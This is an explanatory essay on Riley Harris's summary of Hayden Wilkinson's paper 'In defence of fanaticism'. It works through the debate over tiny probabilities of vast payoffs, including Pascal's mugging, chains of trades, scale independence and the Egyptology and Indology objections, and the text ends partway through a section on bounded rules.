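# Riley Harris's summary of "In defence of fanaticism" and the debate over tiny probabilities

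## Who Riley Harris is and what the summary is about

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than the certainty of a modest one. Most people who encounter the idea dislike it, but Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), defended it in "In defence of fanaticism", published in the journal *Ethics* in 2022. He argues that every way of rejecting the view has worse implications than accepting it. Riley Harris wrote a plain-language summary of the paper, which GPI posted on 9 May 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers.

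Riley Harris is a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford and a former research assistant at GPI. He also writes *Million Year View*, a free newsletter with the tagline "Simple explanations of important research". The newsletter directory Reletter lists 17 issues, including reprints of summaries he first wrote for GPI. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $65,000 for his blog on global priorities research. Much of his own work concerns AI. His profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a paper in progress on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe even without rapid self-improvement. In 2026, after the biologist Richard Dawkins declared the chatbot Claude conscious, Harris and Atheer Al-Khalfa responded by urging readers to remain undecided, according to the *Digital Minds Newsletter*.

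GPI opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry, and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied questions that matter to people who want to do the most good (understood impartially, as the institute put it in its own history). They wrote mostly for other academics. The summaries were meant to make the research accessible to people outside academic philosophy, according to a note above an early one, Francis's *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A grateful reader replied that GPI's papers had "seemed really neat but incomprehensible". Some people found even the summaries too long, and in November 2022 a forum member writing as JKM posted *Mini summaries of GPI papers*, which reduced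 several papers to bullet points.

Several people wrote these summaries, so they are easy to misattribute. Tomi Francis summarised the paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which discusses a puzzle about small probabilities closely related to Wilkinson's. Elliott Thornley, another GPI philosopher, apparently summarised Christian Tarsney's "The epistemic challenge to longtermism". Harris summarised Wilkinson's paper and, in December 2023, David Thorstad's "The scope of longtermism", a sceptical paper about how many of our decisions depend on the far future. He also summarised Thorstad's criticism of the idea that machines will suddenly surpass human intelligence (Harris, May 2024). His summaries therefore do not all support the same side, whatever his own views on AI.

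The Global Priorities Institute's *Summaries of GPI's working papers* does not include a summary of Petra Kosonen's "Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future", which is about whether concern for the far future survives if we ignore tiny probabilities. GPI's final list of publications marks the papers that have summaries, and hers is unmarked. The EA Forum has a summary dated 17 February 2024, but the forum's listing gives its author as Noah Varley, who ran a separate series, *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries*, for papers that GPI had not yet covered.

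Wilkinson's paper was still one of those in January 2024, so it has two summaries, Varley's and then Harris's. Varley's *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* (2024) stays close to the original. It keeps Wilkinson's example of a gift to research on "positronium", an exotic form of matter that might one day run blissful minds. It also gives the principles their technical names and states most of them formally. Harris replaces positronium with simulated brains, moves most of the formal apparatus to footnotes and arranges the argument as three decisions that an opponent of fanaticism has to make. This makes his version easier to follow, but readers can see more easily from Varley's which assumption a critic would have to attack.

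### The £1,500 choice

Harris begins with a donor who has £1,500 to give away. One charity distributes mosquito nets against malaria, and the donation would very likely save a life. The other hopes to create computer simulations of brains, in which morally valuable life could continue indefinitely. The people running it would readily admit that they will very likely fail, since what they want to build is probably physically impossible. Harris asks the reader to suppose that the second project still has a very high expected value.

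Each gift is what philosophers call a prospect, or lottery, an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A prospect's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability: p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, where v₁, v₂, … are the values and p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities. Harris gives no figures for his two charities, so the ones below are invented. One unit of value is one life saved, and a gift that fails achieves nothing.

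| Use of the £1,500 | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Brain simulation, smaller prize | 1 in a trillion | 100 billion | 0.1 |
| Brain simulation, larger prize | 1 in a trillion | 1 quadrillion | 1,000 |
| Brain simulation, fainter chance | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 quintillion | 1,000 |

Expected value theory is the rule that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. With the larger prize, the simulation project's expected value is roughly a thousand times that of the nets. Yet a donor who follows the rule will almost certainly achieve nothing, and a child whom the nets would have saved will probably die. People find this alarming because, as the bottom row of the table shows, dividing the chance by a thousand and multiplying the prize by a thousand leaves the expected value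 unchanged, and this step can be repeated forever.

### Fanaticism in words and in symbols

Harris describes fanaticism as the claim that, for any guaranteed amount of moral value, a very tiny chance of some enormous amount is better. He defines it more precisely in his first footnote. A moral theory, together with its rule for deciding under risk, is fanatical if, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that you would choose a chance ε of getting V over getting v for sure.

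The order of the terms matters. Someone first chooses the sure good and the probability, however small, and only then do we look for a prize big enough to compensate. The prize has to be finite, so the definition does not depend on heaven or any other infinite reward. Someone who rejects fanaticism must hold that for at least one probability above zero and one modest good, no finite prize would be enough, however large. Preferring the nets to this particular simulation project does not commit them to that.

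Expected value theory is fanatical because any prize V greater than v/ε has an expected value, εV, greater than v. If v is one life and ε is one in a trillion, any prize above a trillion lives is enough. Other theories can be fanatical too. Suppose a cautious donor squares every probability before multiplying it by the prize, so that a chance of 1 in 10 counts as 1 in 100. This donor values the larger-prize simulation at a billionth of a life and buys nets instead, but would switch if offered the same one-in-a-trillion chance of more than a trillion trillion lives. The squaring rule is therefore fanatical despite its caution, and it is a toy example of a point Harris mentions in a footnote, that popular alternatives to expected utility reasoning that allow for risk aversion tend to endorse fanaticism too.

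Strictly, a fanatic needs to think only that *some* prize would make the long shot better, and can still prefer giving to the nets when the prize is as small as the one in the table's smaller-prize row. Harris's opening is therefore not quite accurate when it says that fanaticism is the view on which the second charity is better. A commenter on Varley's summary made much the same point. Arguments for fanaticism let us make the payoff as large as we like, but real projects have payoffs of a particular size, and we need a further rule, such as expected value, to rank them.

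The two summaries also differ slightly in wording, since Harris's footnote is about what you would *choose* and Varley's definition is about which lottery is *better*. Wilkinson's conclusion, as Varley reports it, is also about what is better. Someone could agree that the long shot is better and still deny that a donor is obliged to take it, perhaps because morality leaves people some freedom with their own money.

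### Why longtermists care

Fanaticism matters beyond specialist debate because it bears on longtermism, the view that the best options available now are often those with the best effects on the far future. Harris (2023) defines longtermism in nearly the same way in *Summary: The scope of longtermism*. According to the usual reasoning, which Kosonen (2023) gives in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, so many people might exist in the future that even a tiny probability of affecting how things go for them outweighs the near-term effects of what we do. This is the same kind of choice as the £1,500 one, with future generations in place of simulated brains.

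Critics can therefore attack longtermism by attacking fanaticism. If no sensible theory lets tiny probabilities of vast payoffs determine our decisions, the usual case for putting the far future first may fail. Varley reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote "The case for strong longtermism", regard objections of this kind as among the strongest against their view, and they cite Wilkinson in reply. How much his defence helps them depends on how small the probabilities are. Longtermists don't need fanaticism if they think we have a decent chance of improving the far future, but they probably do if they think the chance is one in a trillion, and then they must also show that the payoff is large enough.

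### Pascal's mugging

The most famous case against letting tiny probabilities determine our choices is Pascal's mugging, which Harris cites from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days of life in return. You don't believe him, but you aren't certain that he is lying, so suppose you put the chance that he will deliver at one in a quadrillion. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then a thousand happy days, far more than the wallet is worth. If you lower your estimate of the probability, he can promise a larger reward.

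Many people think the story refutes expected value theory, because the theory implies that you ought to hand over the wallet and plainly you ought not to. The argument is forceful partly because the stranger needs no evidence or weapon, only a large enough number, and anyone who reasons by expected value seems open to the same trick from the next person who tries it. The complaint is older than the story, and Harris's list of writers who count fanaticism against a theory starts with Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and the Comte de Buffon in 1777. In her interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen names Pascal's mugging among the cases that led people to propose probability discounting, which means treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero when deciding.

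A defender of expected value has a fairly good answer to the mugger. Bigger promises are less believable, and if your confidence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, he gains nothing by raising his offer. A reader of Varley's summary wondered whether Wilkinson would really give his wallet to someone who tried the mugger's script on him, and this reasoning may explain why he need not. But it doesn't answer fanaticism, because the definition holds the probability fixed at ε while the prize grows, so doubts about the stranger's honesty don't apply. Anyone who finds the fanatical verdict absurd even with a fixed probability has to explain why.

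Wilkinson replies that our sense of absurdity is a poor guide here. Unlike Harris, Varley reports some of Wilkinson's evidence. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people cannot tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, we have little reason to trust their intuitions about 1 in a trillion.

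That seems right but limited. The jurors were careless with numbers, but someone who has worked carefully through the table above may still refuse to let a child die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything. Discrediting the intuition against fanaticism also doesn't give anyone a reason to believe fanaticism. To provide one, Wilkinson needs principles that his opponents would be more reluctant to reject than to accept fanaticism, and he looks for them without assuming that expected value theory is true.

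## Why refusing long shots means refusing good trades

Wilkinson first tries the principle that it is worth giving up a little certainty for a vastly larger prize. Harris turns this into a series of trades. You begin with one unit of value for certain, such as one life saved. The first trade multiplies the prize by ten billion and lowers your chance of winning it by 0.00001 percentage points, so you have a 99.99999% chance of saving ten billion lives. The second trade does the same, leaving a 99.99998% chance of saving 10^20 lives. (Harris's text gives the second reduction as 0.0001%, but the percentage that follows shows that this is a slip.) After k trades, the chance is 1 − k/10,000,000 and the prize is 10^(10k).

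| Trades made | Chance of winning | Prize | Share of the remaining chance that the latest trade cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | none |
| 1 | 99.99999% | 10^10 | 0.00001% |
| 5,000,000 | 50% | 10^50,000,000 | 0.00002% |
| 9,999,900 | 0.001% | 10^99,999,000 | about 1% |
| 9,999,999 | 0.00001% | 10^99,999,990 | 50% |

Harris stops after 9,999,999 trades, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a prize whose size takes almost a hundred million digits to write down. If each trade was an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, this long shot is better than saving one life for certain. The final chance could be made as low as you like by reducing the probability less with each trade and making more trades, so the reasoning leads to fanaticism. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to refuse at least one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is itself an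 improvement.

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the example. Every trade removes the same absolute amount of probability, but the final one halves the chance of winning. Someone who gladly gave up a ten-millionth of a near certainty hasn't agreed to halve their chance. One more trade of the same size would reduce it to zero. So a prize ten billion times larger can't always justify losing 0.00001 percentage points, and a critic could refuse the last few trades for this reason. But this doesn't help the critic much, because only the last 99 trades remove 1% or more of the remaining chance, and a critic who refuses all 99 has already swapped a certain life for a chance of one in 100,000.

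The original argument, in Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, avoids the problem by multiplying the chance by 0.999999 at each step, so every trade gives up a millionth of the remaining chance. The chance drops below one in ten million after about 16 million steps and below one in a trillion after about 28 million, but never reaches zero. Wilkinson calls the underlying principle Minimal Tradeoffs. It says there is some fraction r, less than 1, such that for any prize v and any probability p, there is a multiple r* that makes a chance rp of winning r*v better than a chance p of winning v. The fraction r has to be the same at every step. If it could get closer to 1 with each step, the chances might run 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, and never fall below a half.

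Minimal Tradeoffs is a claim about every probability, though, including the tiny ones that worry the critic. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, offer a reason to think that a trade that looks excellent near certainty still looks excellent far from it. Suppose you have a 10% chance of winning a raffle, and a win starts a machine that saves 1,000 lives. You can upgrade the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. Almost everyone would take the upgrade. The next upgrade raises the number saved to 100,000, or 998 if the machine malfunctions. After 1,000 upgrades, a malfunction saves nobody, and you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000. You have made a proportional trade, well away from certainty, through steps that each risked one life.

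This is another chain, so it won't persuade a critic who distrusts chains. But it shows that at some point the critic has to turn down an upgrade that would almost certainly save ten times as many people if you won the raffle, and would at worst save one fewer.

Wilkinson puts little weight on this part of his case. He concedes that denying Minimal Tradeoffs has no obvious problem apart from being counterintuitive, and he thinks his later arguments are stronger. Readers wouldn't know this from Harris's table, which gives all three decisions the same standing. The critic can also explain why every trade looks good even if some are bad. The point where trades stop being worthwhile may be vague, like the point where a heap of sand stops being a heap, so no single trade stands out as bad.

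### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Harris cites Beckstead and Thomas in a footnote for "an analogous argument", but their conclusion differs from Wilkinson's. In their version, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

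Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good prospects are must have one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory is fanatical in almost exactly Wilkinson's sense.
- A *timid* theory sometimes holds that no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

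If a theory isn't timid, then for any prospect there is a better one that is slightly less likely but has a larger payoff. A finite number of slight reductions in probability leads from certainty to any probability above zero, so by transitivity the last prospect is better than the first. The proof works whether the reductions are absolute or proportional, so the objection to Harris's final trades doesn't apply to it.

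A dying person might sensibly refuse to gamble their last year of life. In his summary, Francis therefore changes the tickets so that each saves ten times as many lives as the one before. Each swap then multiplies the expected number of lives saved by almost ten, and timidity is harder to defend when other people bear the losses.

Few people want to give up transitivity, but a commenter on Francis's summary suggested a way to do it, based on three unusual dice. The first has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, the second 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, and the third 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. The second usually beats the first, the third usually beats the second, and the first usually beats the third. If "better" meant "more likely to come out ahead", it wouldn't be transitive. The commenter also saw that this definition ignores how much you win by. All three dice have the same average, whereas in the devil's chain the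 size of the prize is the whole reason for swapping.

Recklessness has its own problem, which Harris's summary leaves out. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory implies that some gamble is better than every one of its possible results. For any payoff x₀, recklessness guarantees a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on without end. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on. It is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁ for sure, and at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃ alone, which is better than x₂ for sure. The same reasoning applies to every later payoff, so whatever you won, you would give it back to play again. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that a gamble is at least as good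 as another when it turns out at least as well whatever happens, which is even harder to believe.

The timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine don't have this problem. Beckstead and Thomas call their result a paradox and don't choose between the competing views. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, goes further and treats the self-defeating gamble as a reason to keep rejecting fanaticism. He argues that some of the objections to non-fanatical theories apply only to the less plausible ones, and that the rest apply to fanaticism in nearly the same form. This affects how we read Harris's table, which lists the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism but has no column for the drawbacks of accepting it.

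### Tarsney's cycle

A critic of fanaticism might claim that reason *requires* us to prefer the sure thing when the long shot's chance is small enough. This is a stronger claim than that the long shot isn't always better, and Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that it is untenable.

He begins by making the choice more realistic. The candidate already has a middling chance of winning, not zero, and a vote raises it very slightly. A person who stays home to watch an hour of television gets a small benefit whoever wins. An anti-fanatic who thinks the hour of television can outweigh a tiny chance of a great good should presumably think so here too. The general view is therefore that, for some improvement and some small probability, we must always prefer improving every possible outcome by that amount to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however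 far apart the two outcomes are.

This conflicts with three modest principles. Every outcome could be at least slightly better. A better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain. And preferences don't go in circles, so if you prefer each option in a series to the one after it, you don't prefer the last to the first. (The mirror-image view about avoiding harms conflicts with the same principles, with "slightly worse" in place of "slightly better".)

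A made-up example shows how the conflict arises. Three states of the world are equally likely, and the numbers are units of improvement. Each trade adds one unit in every state and then removes four units from one of them.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

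If a one-in-three risk counts as small, the general anti-fanatic approves of each trade and ends up with three units for certain instead of four. One in three isn't small, but with a million states each trade would carry only a one-in-a-million chance of loss. The loss in the unlucky state would be 1,000,001 units, and the trader would still finish one unit down in every state.

Tarsney admits that the circle of preferences can be extremely long. If someone ignores differences in probability below 10^-15, their preferences need not form a circle of fewer than 10^15 steps, so nobody is likely to exploit them. Tarsney still thinks circular preferences are a serious problem.

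This argument does not establish fanaticism. To get even a weak version of fanaticism from the same case, Tarsney has to assume full transitivity and completeness, the principle that you either prefer one of any two prospects or regard them as equally good. He doubts completeness, and the version he gets is so weak that theories with a cap on utility satisfy it too. He recommends a middle position on which our preferences may have gaps. In the table, someone might start with only one firm preference, for four units everywhere over three units everywhere. They could make the first two trades, treating each choice as a commitment, and then refuse the third because it would leave them with three units everywhere, which they already rank below the four they started with.

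This is probably also the best reply to Harris's first decision. A person with gaps in their preferences can decline one of the ten million trades without calling it a bad trade or having circular preferences. But they must deny that it is a *better* prospect, so they still count as timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition. Tarsney allows that someone who took the policy to extremes might be unreasonably cautious, though not obviously irrational.

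### Scale independence

Harris's second decision is about whether the size of the stakes should affect our choices. Scale independence is the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. Harris illustrates it with someone who would save one life rather than two and would therefore save two million rather than one million, but this gets the first preference backwards. Someone who prefers saving two lives to one should prefer saving two million to one million.

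Wilkinson argues that a non-fanatic who accepts the principle must ignore some chances whatever the prize. Suppose a non-fanatic believes that no prize, at odds of one in a trillion, is better than saving one life for certain. Now replace the life with something much smaller, such as curing a headache, and say that it is worth a millionth as much. If some prize at those odds were better than curing the headache, we could multiply everything by a million, and a prize a million times larger would be better than saving the life. The non-fanatic has denied exactly that. So no prize at those odds is better than curing the headache, or than any other good, however slight. (Harris's sentence on this step is also reversed. He writes that there can be no value we would prefer for sure to the tiny chance, when he needs there to be none to which we would prefer the tiny chance.)

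The next step is to set out a row of probabilities from certainty down to one in a trillion, as close together as you like. Suppose that for every neighbouring pair, some prize at the lower probability were better than some prize at the higher one. By scale independence, a big enough prize at the lower probability would then beat *any* given prize at the higher. We could therefore trade step by step from the certain headache cure down to the long shot, which the non-fanatic has ruled out. So the row must contain two neighbours where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than any prize at the higher, however small.

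Harris illustrates this with two options. Option 1 offers a prize of 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Option 2 offers a prize of 0.0000001 at a very slightly higher probability. At the critical point in the row, the non-fanatic must choose Option 2. Wilkinson adds that, for the non-fanatic, if you start with the vast prize at the higher probability, losing a tiny amount of probability would be worse than losing almost the entire prize.

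That verdict is hard to accept, but the argument for it is missing a premise. It shows only that Option 1 is *not better* than Option 2. To conclude that Option 2 is better, we need completeness, which Wilkinson says he won't rely on. Someone with incomplete preferences can keep scale independence and have no preference between the two options. Having no preference would still be odd when the choice looks so easy, but much less odd than preferring the minuscule prize.

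Both writers also complain that nobody knows probabilities precisely enough to apply such a theory. This is true, but it is also a problem for fanatics. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, imagines a reliable expert who says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25, and the donor can't tell whether the gift is better than saving one life. Wilkinson replies that fanatics need a great deal of precision but never an unlimited amount, and that having no chance differs in kind from having some chance. Both points seem right, but neither would help the donor decide whether to give.

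### Does the millionth life count for less?

The other option is to give up scale independence. Harris thinks this would be a real loss, because moral value doesn't have diminishing returns. The fifth life you save is worth as much as the first, unlike the fifth ice cream of the day, which you enjoy less.

He is surely right that the lives have equal worth, but scale independence is a principle about gambles, and the equal worth of lives doesn't settle how we should gamble with them. Imagine someone who would rather have a 50% chance of saving three people than save one for certain, but who would rather save a billion people for certain than have a 50% chance of saving three billion. They violate scale independence, but they needn't think that any of the three billion matters less than anyone else. They may simply believe that we should be more careful when so much depends on a single draw.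 Barrett describes the standard way to put this into a theory, in which each additional life adds the same amount of value but less and less *utility*, the quantity that guides decisions.

Wilkinson has a second argument, which Harris's summary doesn't include. He assumes a view of value on which the numbers we attach to outcomes have no natural zero or unit, so we could call one life 1 or 1,000. A rule that treats a gamble over single lives differently from the same gamble over thousands must therefore rely on facts that the theory of value leaves out, which he finds absurd. But the cautious person can say which fact they are relying on: how many people are at stake. Wilkinson points out that this makes their overall theory less simple, though that may be worth accepting to avoid fanaticism.

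The more serious problem is that a rule cautious enough to block fanaticism tends to be too cautious at ordinary odds as well. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In a second version, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings an hour and one second. If ten billion years is close to the limit of utility, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happiness, even though the chances are fifty-fifty. Someone who rejects scale independence needs a rule that avoids this result but is still cautious about long shots, and the bounded rules that most economists favour don't do both.

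Kowalczyk gives another argument against refusing long shots, one that uses neither a chain of trades nor scale independence. A volcano threatens two islands. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island, where there is one person, and has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one, where there are four. Suppose the captain doesn't know who is on which island. Heading for the small island gives each of the five people a 1 in 5 chance of survival, or 3 in 15. Heading for the large one gives each of them 1/3 × 4/5, or 4 in 15. Everyone's chances are better if the boat goes to the large island, so that seems the better choice. It shouldn't matter who gets saved, so it remains the better choice when the captain does know who is where. By the same reasoning, if there are n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, the large island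 is better whenever pm is greater than n, however small p is.

Anyone who still prefers the small island when p is one in a trillion has to say that it can be better to give every person a lower chance of living. They might reasonably care about making sure that somebody survives, since almost certainly nobody will if the boat sets out for the large island at those odds. Kowalczyk accepts that his argument fails against people who ignore small probabilities when they judge what is best overall, but he thinks they are wrong to ignore a possibility that none of the people awaiting rescue could reasonably ignore for themselves.

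## Why distant events start to matter, and what Harris concludes

Many economists favour rules that avoid fanaticism by bounding value. Under these rules, extra value counts for less and less, and no payoff can push the total past a fixed limit. Harris's third decision concerns a side effect. How much another unit of value counts depends on how close the world already is to the limit, and therefore on everything of value anywhere, including things nobody can now change.

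Suppose a hypothetical donor maximises expected utility and assigns a world containing t units of value a utility of u(t) = t/(t + 1000). Utility rises with t but never reaches 1. The donor can either add 10 units for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 10,000.

| Value already in the past | Utility gained from 10 units for certain | Expected utility gained from a 1% chance of 10,000 | Donor's choice |
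|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | sure thing |
| 100 | 0.0082 | 0.0082 | indifferent |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00043 | gamble |

The options are the same in every row, and neither affects the past, yet the donor switches to the gamble once the past contains more than 100 units. The donor never becomes a fanatic, because with any given past, some chances are too small for any prize to make the gamble better than the 10 certain units. But the cut-off for those chances falls from about 0.99% with an empty past to about 0.09% when the past contains 10,000 units.

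This donor violates background independence, the principle that value unaffected by a choice shouldn't change how the options rank. This complaint, known as the Egyptology objection, began in population ethics. If the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, then whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives are part of the average. Jefferson McMahan made the point in 1981, though people often credit Derek Parfit. Wilkinson uses it against people who reject fanaticism.

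The donor can reply that they care about the total, which includes Egypt. This reply is coherent, but few people who refuse Pascal's mugger would expect to need archaeological evidence before deciding.

### Uncertainty about the past

A non-fanatic could accept background independence and say that a *known* amount of past value never changes the ranking. Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about the past would still change it. He relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Few decision theorists reject this principle, and it allows a lot of caution about risk.

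To see the effect of uncertainty, suppose that the past contains some whole number of units from 0 to 999,999, all equally likely. You can add one unit for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 10,000. Suppose also that you want the world's total to reach some target, say 500,000. The certain unit makes the difference only if the past contains exactly 499,999 units, which has a probability of one in a million. The gamble makes the difference if the past falls short by 10,000 units or fewer (a 1% chance) and the gamble also pays off (another 1%), so the probability is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high.

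The gamble has the better chance of reaching any target above 100 that is within its range. The certain unit does better only for the lowest targets, because it guarantees a total of at least 1. Wilkinson removes this exception by choosing a probability distribution with no lower limit, since the past may have contained more misery than happiness. His example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out slowly in both directions. Its scale factor is the distance from the centre within which half of the probability lies. If the sure good is v and the long shot's chance is ε, a scale factor of v/ε is enough to make the long shot stochastically dominant, given a sufficiently large prize. For one life against a one-in-a-trillion chance, that scale factor is a trillion lives.

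So non-fanatics who accept stochastic dominance must sometimes prefer the long shot because of what they don't know about Egypt. Wilkinson considers this milder than depending on what actually happened there, but he gives a worse case involving the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished between about 3300 and 1300 BCE and which archaeologists know less about. Years of research might settle exactly how much value it contained. Whatever they found, a non-fanatic who accepts background independence would then say that the long shot is no better than the sure thing. But before doing the research, they must say that the long shot is better, even though they know that every possible discovery would change their mind.

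Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and finds it the most absurd consequence of all. Harris describes the problem correctly, but his footnote repeats his Egyptology note word for word, so the Indus Valley never appears and a reader could easily take the two objections for one. The objections apply to different people, and the donor in the table faces only the Egyptology one. Because that donor maximises the expectation of a bounded utility, they never have to make a judgement that they know more information would overturn.

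### Fanatics violate the same principles

The Indology objection assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, calls this Negative Reflection and shows that fanatics can't accept it either. Beckstead and Thomas proved that fanaticism implies some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. Suppose two such gambles are run independently, with slightly larger prizes in the second. The second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But whatever the second gamble's result, it is a finite prize, and the first gamble, still unplayed, is better than that prize. The fanatic therefore violates Negative Reflection by preferring the second gamble now, even though they would prefer the first after learning any result of the second.

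This is the same problem as in the Indology case, except that the uncertainty is about dice instead of archaeology. Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false, so Wilkinson's original premises contradict one another. Barrett's general complaint in *In Defence of Moderation*, that fanatics share many of the difficulties they find in their opponents' views, is persuasive here. Harris's table lists acting against what you know you would later think as a drawback of rejecting fanaticism, but accepting fanaticism has a version of the same drawback.

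Russell also finds a smaller difficulty. Some people think that a three-day hike and a moving one-person show are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they aren't equally good, and adding a free sticker to one doesn't make it better than the other. Suppose one ticket gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. Another gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first ticket offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of a sticker, so it is better by stochastic dominance. Yet however the coin lands, you won't think that the first ticket's result is better than the second's. Anyone who allows incomparable goods must therefore give up Negative Reflection or stochastic dominance, and Wilkinson's paper leaves room for incomparable prospects.

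Russell objects to separability, the general principle that would support Beckstead and Thomas's own argument from distant events. Under separability, adding the same distant prospect to both options never changes their ranking, even when the prospect is uncertain. Wilkinson accepts the objection in *Egyptology and fanaticism* (2024) and gives a simple version of it. In a St Petersburg game, you save 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Option H lets you play if a coin lands heads and gives you nothing if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse, and the two options are equally good. Now suppose someone in a distant galaxy has a copy of H that depends on the same coin.

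| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved with H here and H there | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Lives saved with T here and H there | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

T is now better, even though nothing you do affects the other galaxy. So if only the number of lives matters, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance sometimes has to take distant events into account, whether or not they are a fanatic.

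### Rebuilding the argument

Wilkinson repairs the argument by applying separability only when the distant events are statistically independent of your options. The restricted principle doesn't apply to the table, where one coin controls both games. It does apply to what happened on the Nile, because that doesn't depend on how your gamble turns out. Combined with stochastic dominance and the Cauchy distribution, the restricted principle again leads to fanaticism, and Wilkinson knows of no contradiction in the new premises.

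Russell had considered a different restriction, to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and asked why anyone should believe the restricted principle but not the general one. Wilkinson answers this for his own version by pointing out that, whatever happened in Egypt, you face the same pair of options with a constant added to every outcome. If you would rank that pair the same way whatever you learned about Egypt, you should rank it that way now. The fanatic's two gambles are different, because learning the outcome of one replaces it with a fixed value and so changes the choice.

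This seems to me a real difference, and it restores some of the force of the Indology objection.

People who bound value with a rule like t/(t + 1000) have no reason to accept the principle, because they already deny that adding a constant leaves a choice the same. Wilkinson also points out that the principle, combined with stochastic dominance, implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, as well as fanaticism. It would then be a mistake to prefer saving ten people for certain over a 50% chance of saving 21, and many people will reject the principle rather than give up that much caution.

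Wilkinson took this mathematics from Tarsney, who draws a more moderate conclusion from it. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general rule of choice and accepts that uncertainty about things our choices don't affect can change what we ought to do. He compares this to choosing a pension fund. The saver cares about her total wealth at 65, so she should consider uncertainty about her other assets. With enough such uncertainty, ordinary gambles with a higher expected value become compulsory, but gambles that depend on extremely small chances of vast payoffs can remain optional. The title of his 2025 paper in *Noûs*, "Expected value, to a point", sums up this position.

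Tarsney's view may help the anti-fanatic less than it seems to. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks we are so uncertain about the number of inhabited planets that many long shots are compulsory at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because, on his view, even the wildest wager is never worse than the safe option, only incomparable with it.

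### Bounded rules that ignore Egypt

Harris presents the third decision as a choice between depending on distant facts and depending on beliefs about them. Russell describes two bounded rules that depend on neither, though each has its own odd feature.

One rule sets separate limits on nearby and faraway value and adds the two utilities together. Events in Egypt then contribute the same amount to every option, so they don't affect the comparison. But once the value in a distant galaxy is close to its limit, no number of extra happy lives there could make up for a large loss here.

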